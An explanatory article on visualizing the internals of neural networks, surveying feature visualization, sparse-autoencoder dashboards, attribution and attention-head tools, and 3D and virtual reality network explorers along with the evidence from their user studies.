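# Exploring neural networks through game-like 3D interfaces: what has been tried and what it would take

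## What there is to draw inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Programmers choose the plan of the calculation, and an automatic process called training sets the numbers to multiply by, adjusting them until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody can tell what those numbers do by reading them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people who look inside see "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what the numbers are doing.

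Most interpretability researchers look at flat charts, tables and web pages. A smaller and more mixed group of researchers, hobbyists and forum writers has tried to use game engines, virtual reality headsets, browser graphics and Minecraft to let people walk or fly through the inside of a network. Whether this helps depends a good deal on what they draw, and there are several quite different things in a network to draw.

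### One unit, worked by hand

The smallest part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a fixed number called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.3. For the inputs 1 and 2, the sum is:

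> 0.5 × 1 + (−0.25) × 2 + 0.3 = 0.3

The total is positive, so the unit outputs 0.3, which is called its activation. If the second input changes from 2 to 4, the total drops to −0.2 and the activation becomes 0. The weights stay the same because they are part of the network and are fixed once training ends, whereas each activation is specific to one input. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) presents a browser tool that displays a neuron's weighted sum whenever the user points at it.

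A layer is a set of units that work side by side, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Networks vary widely in size. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained copies of a small language model with 12 layers and 125,143,296 parameters, the numbers set during training. Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. If a designer drew each parameter as a cube one millimetre wide and packed the cubes into a larger cube, Oskin's model would be half a metre on a side and fit on a desk. Kimi K3 would be about 14 metres on a side, with only 0.04% of its small cubes on the surface, where a visitor could see them.

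### Image classifiers and language models

Two kinds of network turn up again and again in the attempts to build such places.

A convolutional image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes the picture as a block of numbers with a width, a height and a depth. A colour photograph has a depth of three, with one sheet each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a new sheet, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, so its output is a stack of sheets, or channels, and the next layer slides its own filters over that stack. Pooling layers in between shrink the sheets, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.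 *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes trained filters as detectors for particular patterns. Early layers pick out edges, and deeper ones respond to more complex shapes.

A transformer language model, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Oskin's model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and holds a list of 768 numbers for each of them. Such a list is an embedding, and other networks use embeddings for images or whole documents. The list then passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps like this, leaving out some rescaling:

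> h′ = h + Attention(h)
>
> new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the running list of numbers at each token's position, called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions by giving each one a blend of numbers from itself and the positions before it, in proportions that the model computes for each input. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It is a small network much like the one worked by hand above, with 3,072 hidden units per layer in Oskin's model. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, a program picks a likely next token, appends it and runs the model again.

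Early work on image classifiers found units with an obvious meaning. Amodei describes one that responds to cars and draws on other units that respond to wheels lower down in the picture. Few units in language models are this clear, and most respond to several things with no evident connection. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, often spread over many units, that correspond to something recognizable, such as dog snouts or legal language. Anthropic found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

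*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word "feature" in current research: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations (a fixed mixture of many units), an element that a sparse autoencoder has learned, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour). Barez and colleagues add the condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour to match. A glowing orb labelled "legal language" could stand for any of the four, and its appearance would not show whether anyone had tested the condition.

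### Layers have an order, units have no position

Some of a network's structure translates into space. Layers come one after another, because each uses the output of the one before. In a convolutional network, the width and height of each feature map correspond to the width and height of the picture. In a language model, the tokens form a row.

Inside a layer there is nothing of the kind. Suppose the unit worked by hand above, with its activation of 0.3, has a neighbour with an activation of 0.9, and a unit in the next layer multiplies the two by 2 and 1:

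> 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5

Listing the neighbour first doesn't change the total of 1.5, as long as every weight stays attached to its own unit. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with making this observation in 1990. Hidden units have "no canonical ordering", as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) puts it, but shuffling the positions within a convolutional filter does change what the network computes. If a virtual reality scene places unit 17 beside unit 18, their closeness reflects only the order in which a file lists them.

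The residual stream of a transformer constrains the choice of coordinates even less. Every part of the model that takes numbers from it or adds numbers to it does so through a table of weights, so one can rotate the space of activations, adjust the tables to compensate, and get the same function in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, after a small change to its normalization step. The rotation worsened the model's predictions by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. They ran their experiments because ordinary training does make a few coordinates special. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached unusually large values. Elhage and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of Adam, the algorithm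 that adjusted the weights, since models trained without such special coordinates performed just as well.

Separate training runs also give a model's internal concepts different orientations. Oskin lined up two copies of the same model by their outputs and found their internal concepts about 90° apart, the angle expected between unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes the general hypothesis that trained transformers of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation. A map that uses raw coordinates as its axes would then be useful for only one training run.

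A designer could instead draw distances, placing two inputs close together when the network responds to them in similar ways. Distances are a better choice because reordering units and rotating the space don't change them, but rescaling a unit can. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of the earlier unit with activation 0.3 by ten, and divide its outgoing weight by ten, its activation becomes 3.0. The total in the next layer is still 1.5, but any picture that draws activations as heights or distances changes a lot. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out which changes like this are possible in networks with one hidden layer. A broad class of them can be reduced to adding, duplicating and scaling features. They built networks that compute exactly the same function even though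 the patterns of similarity between their activations are almost uncorrelated. They also found conditions under which choosing the version with the smallest weights determines the geometry. Their proofs don't address how much of this freedom a large trained transformer uses.

Activations can still have a definite shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, a task that requires a running count of characters. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve resembling a helix. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed the model's line breaks accordingly, which shows that the curve plays a role in the computation. Capturing 95% of the curve's variation takes six dimensions, so they drew it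 as two separate 3D plots. Showing such a curve in a single scene requires a projection, a rule for turning many coordinates into two or three, which always distorts something.

Units can also be given positions through training. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, arranged the units of a language model's attention layers on a square grid and trained it with connections that favour neighbours, so that units with similar responses ended up near each other. On a standard set of language tasks the model scored 75.3, against 76.9 for an ordinary model with the same single-head attention. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, got a similar effect by adding a penalty during training, and one of their image classifiers lost 3% in performance. Nearness is meaningful in these networks, but the researchers still chose the grid beforehand, and Binhuraib and colleagues note that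 a line or a 3D block would have been possible too. Deb and colleagues point out that most networks have no systematic arrangement of units.

Every picture of a network, whether 3D or flat, rests on a choice by its designer. *Net2Vis* (2019) compared diagrams of convolutional networks and found that 56.7% did not show the number of channels, while the rest used text, the shapes of the boxes, or both.

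### Four things a designer can draw

The most literal thing to draw is the wiring, meaning which units feed which and how strongly. The wiring is the same for every input, so it can't show on its own why the network gave one answer rather than another. In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) interviewed three developers about debugging networks and found them more interested in activations than in weights, though their wishes varied a lot. Some large models also leave much of their wiring unused for any given token. DeepSeek reports that its V4 Pro model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters to process each token.

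A scene can instead show the activations for one input, usually as brightness, colour or height, so the viewer at least sees the network processing an input. There are still too many values to draw easily. The MLP layers of Oskin's small model produce 36,864 activations for every token, or about 75 million for an input of the maximum length, which is close to the number of weights in those layers.

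Each point in a map of features or embeddings is a word, an image or a feature, and similar items sit close together. The map doesn't show the network's connections.

A designer can also draw the environment that a network represents. Some networks contain a world model, which represents the state of an environment and predicts how it will change. If the environment is a road or a room, it already has a shape, so the designer doesn't need to invent one. But such a scene doesn't show how the network computes what it represents. Spinner and colleagues' inventory of the data in a deep learning project, which runs from architecture graphs to activations, has no entry for this kind of picture.

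### What makes an interface game-like

A game-like interface is a rendered 3D scene that the user moves through and whose objects respond to the user. A full game also has a goal, something to find, fix or finish, and a way to tell whether the player has done it. Most attempts have no goal. Some let the user act on objects in the scene, while others only let the user move through it, as with a model that the user can orbit with a mouse but not act on.

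Four questions make the attempts comparable:

1. What does the designer map to space? A position may stand for a layer, for similarity, for a place in a picture, or for nothing.
2. Are the data live? NeuroViz trains a small network in the browser while the user watches. Kasner and Dušek (2026), in *AnimatedLLM*, recorded the outputs of several language models on chosen inputs beforehand, so their users see genuine model outputs but only for prompts already on the list.
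3. What can the user do? AnimatedLLM lets people play, pause and step through an animation. Changing an activation or a weight on purpose and observing the output, which researchers call an intervention, asks far more of the software.
4. What did anyone learn?

The last question is the one designers most often replace with a different one. Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students to spend five to seven minutes with each of seven tools, including their own, and then fill in a questionnaire. NeuroViz scored 81 out of 100 for usability, and a 3D walkthrough of a small language model scored 67. These scores measure how the students felt about the tools. The study didn't test what they understood afterwards or whether they had found out anything true about a network. In their work on line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues tested a claim about what the curve does by altering the activations.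 The claim could have failed this test, because the model might have kept breaking its lines in the same places.

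## The flat tools researchers use now

A 3D view of a network competes with tools that researchers already have, nearly all of which are web pages. Most of these tools help with the narrow question of what makes a particular unit or feature respond. To find out, a researcher can either run many real inputs through the network and look at the ones that produce the highest activations, or build an input from scratch that produces a higher activation than any of them.

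### Building a picture from noise

Feature visualization takes the second route. The recipe that later researchers mostly use, or argue with, comes from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. They worked on InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In general form, the task is to find the image

> x* = argmax over x of ( a(x) − λR(x) )

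where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and read off a(x).
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if the pixel became brighter. Training relies on the same calculation, but there the weights change and here the pixels do.
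4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Go back to step 2. Olah and colleagues repeated the loop 2,560 times per image.

For the two-input unit from the previous section, the gradient is the pair of weights, 0.5 and −0.25. A step of size 1 moves the inputs from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 1.75, and the activation rises from 0.3 to 0.6125. In a unit many layers deep, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the search needs many small steps.

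Optimizing an image only to activate a unit strongly fills it with fine-grained noise that looks like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add a penalty or some other form of regularization, meaning any pressure that keeps the image natural. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise but also removes real edges. Using a second network trained to produce realistic images gives the most photographic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study. Olah and colleagues mainly relied on small random changes to the image. Before each step they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

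"Feature Visualization" generates synthetic images that activate a unit instead of relying only on ImageNet's more than one million photographs, because photographs mix up what a unit responds to with whatever tends to appear beside it. But a single synthetic image can mislead too. For one unit, the method produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, eyes included. Generating several different images for the same unit gave some without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The photographs that activated it supported this, and they included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

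### Testing the pictures on people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such pictures help people predict a channel's activations. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, which were either synthetic or, as a baseline, photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate that channel strongly. In the first experiment, with 10 people, they chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, against 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew convolutional networks.

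*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this kind of test. It reran a later version but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out the wrong answer. The 82% and 92% are therefore probably somewhat inflated. The flaw is less likely to explain the gap between them, because participants also scored higher with photographs, 73% to 65%, when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

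Another worry is that the pictures might have little to do with how a network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) begin *Don't trust your eyes* by showing that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that tells photographs apart from the half-formed images in a visualization run with 99.49% accuracy. Its output makes a new unit copy a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when the input is synthetic. Visualizing the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, though among photographs only feathers activate it. Rewiring the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%.

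Few people have a reason to sabotage a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They took the synthetic image for a class, such as cats, and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those from real cat photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those from photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. They recommend using such synthetic images to explore a network and form guesses about it, not to confirm those guesses.

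They also proved that knowing which image activates a unit most, and which least, doesn't determine how the unit responds to the images in between, since another unit can share both extremes and behave differently everywhere else. Without strong extra knowledge about the unit, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof rules out only a guarantee, and Borowski's participants did guess well above chance, although their new photographs came from the extremes, where guessing is easiest.

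*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to make the pictures less ugly by changing the goal of the optimization. It adjusts the pixels until activations across several layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs. For units in the middle of a network, it gives more weight to the activations that matter to the chosen unit. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the correct class in 67% of VITAL's pictures for one standard network, compared with 13% for MACO, a leading earlier method, and 69% for real photographs. The 58 participants in a user study also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. These results measure how recognizable the pictures are, and some of the improvement probably comes from the photographs whose statistics the method borrows, so it is still hard to tell the network's contribution from the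 regularizer's.

Colin and colleagues designed a stricter test. They showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps for one feature, and asked them to click where that feature would respond in a new photograph. Scores for six networks ranged from 71 to 86, on a scale where chance is 50. In a companion task, participants wrote descriptions of features and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features scored lowest in the clicking task, and their descriptions of its features agreed least. A designer who asks users only whether a view of a network made sense could easily pick the wrong view.

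### Two early maps

Feature visualization yields one picture per unit, and a network has thousands of units. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) arranges feature visualizations on a map. The method runs a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and saves one layer's activations at one random position in each photograph. This gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers. A projection method called UMAP lays these lists out on a plane, keeping similar ones close together. A grid divides the plane into cells, and each cell shows a feature visualization of the average activations inside it.

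In the map of a middle layer, animal heads are at the top left. Below them are fur and animals' backs, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. Text is on the other side of the map, with people above it. Viewers can highlight the cells that support a particular label. For "fireboat", these cells show windows, cranes and water, though the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. The atlas also helped explain why pasting a baseball into a picture can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Olah's *Introducing activation atlases* describes another case, involving noodles, in which the network relied on a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer.

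Some paths across the map look meaningful, such as one from a single piece of fruit to many. The researchers drew these paths on the flat projection and warn that they don't know what the paths do in the original space. The map also shows only the activations produced by the million photographs they used.

Microscope, which OpenAI released in 2020, covers every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, arranged according to the network's structure. According to InfoQ (2020), it shows each model as a graph of connected layers, and the pages for individual units show feature visualizations alongside real images that strongly activate them. Users find things by knowing where they are in the network, rather than by what they resemble, as in an atlas.

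### From activations to features

Nudging pixels works because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A word can't become slightly more like another word and still be a word, so tools for language models depend much more on real examples. They also have the problem that single units respond to several unconnected things, and the usual remedy is the sparse autoencoder. Its calculation, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give it, has two lines:

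> z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
>
> x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns the model's activations x into a much longer list z, with one number per feature. The function f is usually ReLU or something close to it. The second line tries to rebuild x by adding up the features, each of which contributes a fixed direction (its column in W_dec) multiplied by its number in z. A common form of training minimizes

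> ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z|

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the numbers in z few and small.

A small example shows why this picks out patterns. Suppose the activations are two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and there are three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activations with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8λ. The third can do it alone with a strength of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. If that combination recurs in the data, training favours a feature for it. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues use for a small model called Gemma 2 2B expand 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, giving 425,984 features in total, all initially unnamed.

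### Reading a dashboard

Researchers usually look at features on dashboards. Neuronpedia, a website that began as a game, hosts a large number of these dashboards. Here is one of its pages, from top to bottom.

| On the page | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| GPT2-Small | The model, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI |
| MLP Post, 9-MLP-OAI | The activations come from the hidden units of the MLP in layer 9 (counting from zero), and the autoencoder comes from OpenAI |
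| 23320, with "Prev" and "Next" | The feature's number, with buttons that lead to 23319 and 23321 |
| Explanation | "phrases that are calls to action for reader engagement", specifically "let" followed by "us know" |
| oai_token-act-pair, gpt-4-turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, wrote the explanation from a list of tokens and their activations |
| No Scores | The page has no measurement of how well the explanation predicts the activations |
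| Top Features by Cosine Similarity | The features whose directions are closest to this one's |
| 24,576 prompts, 128 tokens each; openwebtext | The text in which the site looks for examples, about 3.1 million tokens from the web |
| Activations, Test Field, Steer | Example texts, a box for the user's own text, and a control that strengthens or suppresses the feature |

The explanation is a guess by a language model, and here it has no score. A user can test it in a minute by typing "let us know", "let me know" and "let us go" into the test field. A strong response to "let me know" would make the explanation too narrow. Steering tests something else, namely whether the feature affects what the model writes. It adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

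> new activations = activations + strength × direction

Features, like units, have no natural order, so clicking "Prev" or "Next" takes the user to an arbitrary feature. The list of similar features is the only part of the page that shows which features are close to feature 23320.

### Searching by concept

ConceptViz is meant to provide the missing overview. The user types a concept, and the tool ranks the layers by how many closely matching features each has. It then shows the features of one layer as a flat map with coloured, labelled regions and a red pin for the query. Zooming in splits the regions into finer ones.

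A feature's place on this map depends on its explanation, which Neuronpedia supplies and the language model GPT-4o mini wrote. Li and colleagues convert each explanation into an embedding of 3,072 numbers and use UMAP to project the embeddings onto a plane. Two features are close together if the language model described them in similar words. The map is a good index to the descriptions, but it doesn't use the features' own directions in Gemma.

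Li and colleagues' tool includes ways to catch bad descriptions. One plot compares how strongly a feature responds to each sample text with how well the text fits the description. For a feature described as being about plants, the plot revealed a text that activated the feature strongly but fit the description poorly, in which "plant" meant a factory. A user also found two neighboring features that both respond to superhero names. Typing in more names distinguished the two, because one responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong. That feature seems to track entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general.

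Twelve computer science students tried ConceptViz. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice, then answered ten questions. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and most called the exploration enjoyable. One complained that relevant and irrelevant features were not well separated on the map. The study had no comparison tool and collected only ratings and comments, so the results don't show whether people find the right feature more often with the map than with a plain search box.

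### Following one calculation

An attribution graph covers the many features active on a single text, whereas a dashboard covers one feature across many texts. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, those features and the possible next tokens, and each arrow has a number for how much one node contributed to another. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of it adds 0.3 to a later feature, the arrow between them has a weight of 0.6. Researchers remove the weak arrows and read what remains as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, which they can test by suppressing a feature and running the model again. Neuronpedia includes a circuit tracer for this work.

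Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) built *InTraVisTo*, a similar but coarser tool that works with whole parts of a layer. One view is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, where each cell shows the word closest to the model's state at that point. A second view draws the flow of influence between attention, MLPs and the residual stream as bands of varying width. They asked a model to reverse the number 13843234, and it answered 43234381, with the 8 and the 3 in the wrong order. In the grid, they found that an MLP four layers from the end had produced an 8 at the right position, but it had not reached the output. When they inserted the embedding of "8" there, the model put the two digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end. This doesn't fully establish what caused the error, since inserting the right answer near a model's output might well produce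 the right answer whatever the original fault was.

Attribution graphs usually take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a model drew on one earlier word and not another. Attention heads, several of which work side by side in each attention layer, make that selection. One part of a head determines which earlier tokens it takes information from, or "attends to", and another part determines what it copies from them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presents Anthropic's tool for studying heads. The tool opens with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model, and the user chooses what each axis measures. Clicking on a head brings up texts where it is most active, and hovering over a word shows where the head attends from that word. For any pair of words, the tool can list the features that made the head connect them.

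One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches rhymes. From the end of "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", and the listed features concern the "ee" sound at the end of a line. Another head, already known to help track line width, also joins long words that the model receives in pieces and years such as 1776, which arrives as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that was not apparent from the example texts or the feature lists.

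A third head was harder to interpret because its examples were full of places and people, with no clear rule, so the researchers typed in sentences of their own. They wrote 185 that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to the others. Then they went back to a puzzling example, a text about a trip to Zambia in which the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier head had copied Zambia features from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a". Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does.

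In this example, a 3D scene that drew attention as beams of light between floating words would show a bright beam from "Ivory" to "a" but nothing that explains it. HeadVis got further toward an explanation because its users could write new sentences, swap words and rank all the heads by how strongly they connected any two words, such as the "a" and the charity's name. The open-source version leaves out the head ranking and the box for typing sentences.

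### What users ask for, and what is missing

There is little evidence about what researchers want. *Visualizing Interpretability* (Davis, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a short survey and one interview. Its chart of the features people value most shows only two responses. The complaints Davis collected are still believable: the work is scattered across separate tools, and it is hard to get a detailed explanation of just the units one cares about. Shivam Raval, the Harvard doctoral student he interviewed, valued interactive graphics for forming and checking hypotheses, stressed the importance of manipulating activations, and worried that researchers may be reluctant to try new tools. Davis's prototype uses flow diagrams, nested rectangles and binned scatter plots, all flat.

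The better tools let the user search or sort to find a promising feature or head, follow links to related ones, and see real inputs beside any label. Neuronpedia, ConceptViz and InTraVisTo also let the user intervene on the model's activations. A 3D scene without these functions would be less useful than the flat tools, however good it looked.

The flat tools are weakest at giving an overview. A dashboard shows one feature and a short list of similar ones, but not whether the feature belongs to a crowded region or stands alone. But activation atlases and ConceptViz already offer an overview in two dimensions, so a 3D designer needs a use for the third, which could represent layers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows a vague "mammalian" area in one layer separating into distinct groups over the next few, but readers have to compare separate maps to see this. Stacking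 the maps would let them follow one region upwards, provided the designer aligned the layouts, which UMAP doesn't do by itself.

In *Semantic Pathway* (2025), Singh and Mueller drew a two-dimensional picture of the path each word's embedding takes through the 12 layers of GPT-2. They already had to hide some layers to keep the picture readable, and they expect clutter with longer texts. They also advise against reading exact distances from their projection. A third dimension would give the paths more room, but some would then pass in front of others.

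## Walking through image classifiers in virtual reality

Convolutional image classifiers are easy to lay out in 3D because their feature maps are flat. A designer can place each layer's maps side by side and use the third dimension to stack the layers in order. Many people who have built 3D scenes of a network's wiring started with such a classifier, often one that recognizes handwritten digits.

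### A digit recognizer in a web page

*An Interactive Node-Link Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Harley, 2015) presents a digit recognizer that runs in a browser. The user draws a number on a pad, and the network processes the drawing after every stroke. The network appears as a tower of layers, with the drawing at the bottom and the ten possible digits at the top. Each node's colour and brightness show its activation, so a user who turns a 1 into a 2 can watch the node for 1 fade as the node for 2 lights up.

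The network is tiny by current standards, but it is already too big to draw in full. Its input has 32 × 32 = 1,024 nodes. A 5-by-5 filter fits into a picture of that size in 28 × 28 positions, so the six filters of the first layer produce 4,704 activations, and the whole tower has about 9,100 nodes. The connections are a bigger problem. Harley also trained a simpler network, with layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 nodes, in which each node takes input from every node in the layer below:

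> 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 connections

Drawing that many lines would fill the gaps between the layers, so the page shows the connections into a node only when the user points at it. Clicking on a node shows its inputs, its output and the calculation between them. For a convolutional node, the user also sees the filter and the patch of the picture under it. According to Popular Science's *Gaze Inside The Mind Of Artificial Intelligence With This Neural Network Visualizer*, the tower shows only what the picture looks like after each step. To see the step itself, the user has to click on nodes one at a time.

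Harley's formal evaluation covered only speed. On a desktop computer, the page responded to a pen stroke in 36 milliseconds on average, well under the 100 milliseconds at which people start to notice a delay. He wrote that a proper test of the page's value for teaching would be a randomized trial with machine learning students, and left that to future work. After informal testing, he removed an early version's "Go" button, which sent the finished drawing to the network, because people couldn't see why nothing happened when they drew.

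### A room with five display areas

Harley's users look at the network from outside, while headsets let people stand next to it. Andreas Schreiber's group at the German Aerospace Center was among the first to try this. Early on, Schreiber and Bock built a 3D network in the Unreal game engine. Inkarbekov, Monahan and Pearlmutter (2023) count it as a virtual reality system in *Visualization of AI Systems in Virtual Reality*, a review of 18 studies. Oberhauser objects in *VR-ANN* that Schreiber and Bock's 2019 paper mentions virtual reality only in its title, and that their scene leaves out the connections between layers.

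The group's next prototype certainly used a headset. In *Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality for Machine Learning*, Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues (2019) built a bright room in the Unity game engine, with four walls, a floor and open sky instead of a ceiling. They chose a closed room over an endless plain to help people keep their bearings and reduce motion sickness, and left out windows and furniture so that nothing would distract from the network.

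Information appears in five places:

- On the floor in front of the user is a 3D model of the network. Selecting a layer there changes what the other areas show.
- The wall behind the model shows the selected layer's input, its operation and its output. For a convolutional layer, this means its filters and the feature maps they produce.
- The left and right walls, which count as two areas, give more detail about items on the main wall.
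- A panel on the floor to the left lists the layer's settings and the dimensions of the data going in and coming out.

In the model on the floor, each layer is a box sized according to the layer's output. The simplified code that Meissler and colleagues printed has a convolutional layer with 32 3-by-3 filters, followed by a 2-by-2 pooling layer. For a 28-by-28-pixel digit, the convolutional layer produces 32 sheets of 26 by 26, and the pooling layer shrinks each to 13 by 13. The second box is therefore half as wide and half as high as the first, but just as deep. A newcomer can see at a glance how the data change shape, which is hard to tell from a list of layer names.

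The boxes are also the only part of the scene that uses the third dimension to show data. The filters and feature maps on the walls are flat grey images made with an ordinary plotting library. A user can pick another input picture and see new feature maps, but cannot change a weight or an activation.

### What 14 people thought of it

Meissler and colleagues tested the room with 14 people, ten of them women, with an average age of 28. All worked in computer science, all but one had used virtual reality before, and most knew little or nothing about convolutional networks. They read an introductory text, then put on the headset and explored, asking questions whenever they liked. Sessions took about 30 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated seven aspects of the experience from 1 to 7, including how natural the movement felt, how clear the visualization was and how well they could concentrate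 compared with working at a screen. They also rated their own knowledge of networks before the session, after reading the text and after exploring the room.

The ratings were good. Participants called the room comfortable and fun, and half said the headset shut out distractions. They felt they knew more at the end, though one said the visualization alone would not give a deeper understanding. Half also thought the tool could work as a 2D or 3D desktop application, which is a fair criticism because most of the content is flat pictures on walls.

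These results support the modest claim that newcomers can find their way around such a room and enjoy it. Nobody took a test, so the study can't show that they learned anything. Measuring self-rated knowledge after the text as well as after the room was sensible, but the last rating still mixes the effect of the room with the effects of spending more time on the subject and having someone there to answer questions. Meissler and colleagues concede most of this and planned a desktop version for comparison, but they also write that the result definitely shows that virtual reality does not distract people from learning. Only a comparison could show that, and they cite an earlier experiment in which adding a headset to a simulated science lab made students feel more present and learn less.

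Queck, Wohlan and Schreiber later built another room of this kind and asked five people to think aloud while using it. Inkarbekov and colleagues report that the users found the room intuitive, but that some could not work out how the input related to the feature maps, and that the pooling layers looked too much like everything else. Five people is a very small sample, but their complaints are more useful to a designer than a high average rating because they show what to fix.

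### Wiring for experts, and the problem of scale

Teachers often draw networks as dots joined by lines, but professionals seldom use such diagrams in their work. Bellgardt, Scheiderer and Kuhlen (2020), in *An Immersive Node-Link Visualization of Artificial Neural Networks for Machine Learning Experts*, suspected that experts would also benefit from seeing the whole network. Their system, from Aachen, arranges neurons in circles, stacks the circles into layers and lets the user fly among them. They adapted it to a real research project, which Oberhauser describes as image processing for a robot, and asked experts to review the system. The experts considered it helpful, but their opinion doesn't establish that anyone understood the network better or found a fault sooner. Work in Aachen continued at least until Bellgardt's doctoral dissertation, *Increasing immersion in machine learning pipelines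 for mechanical engineering* (2025).

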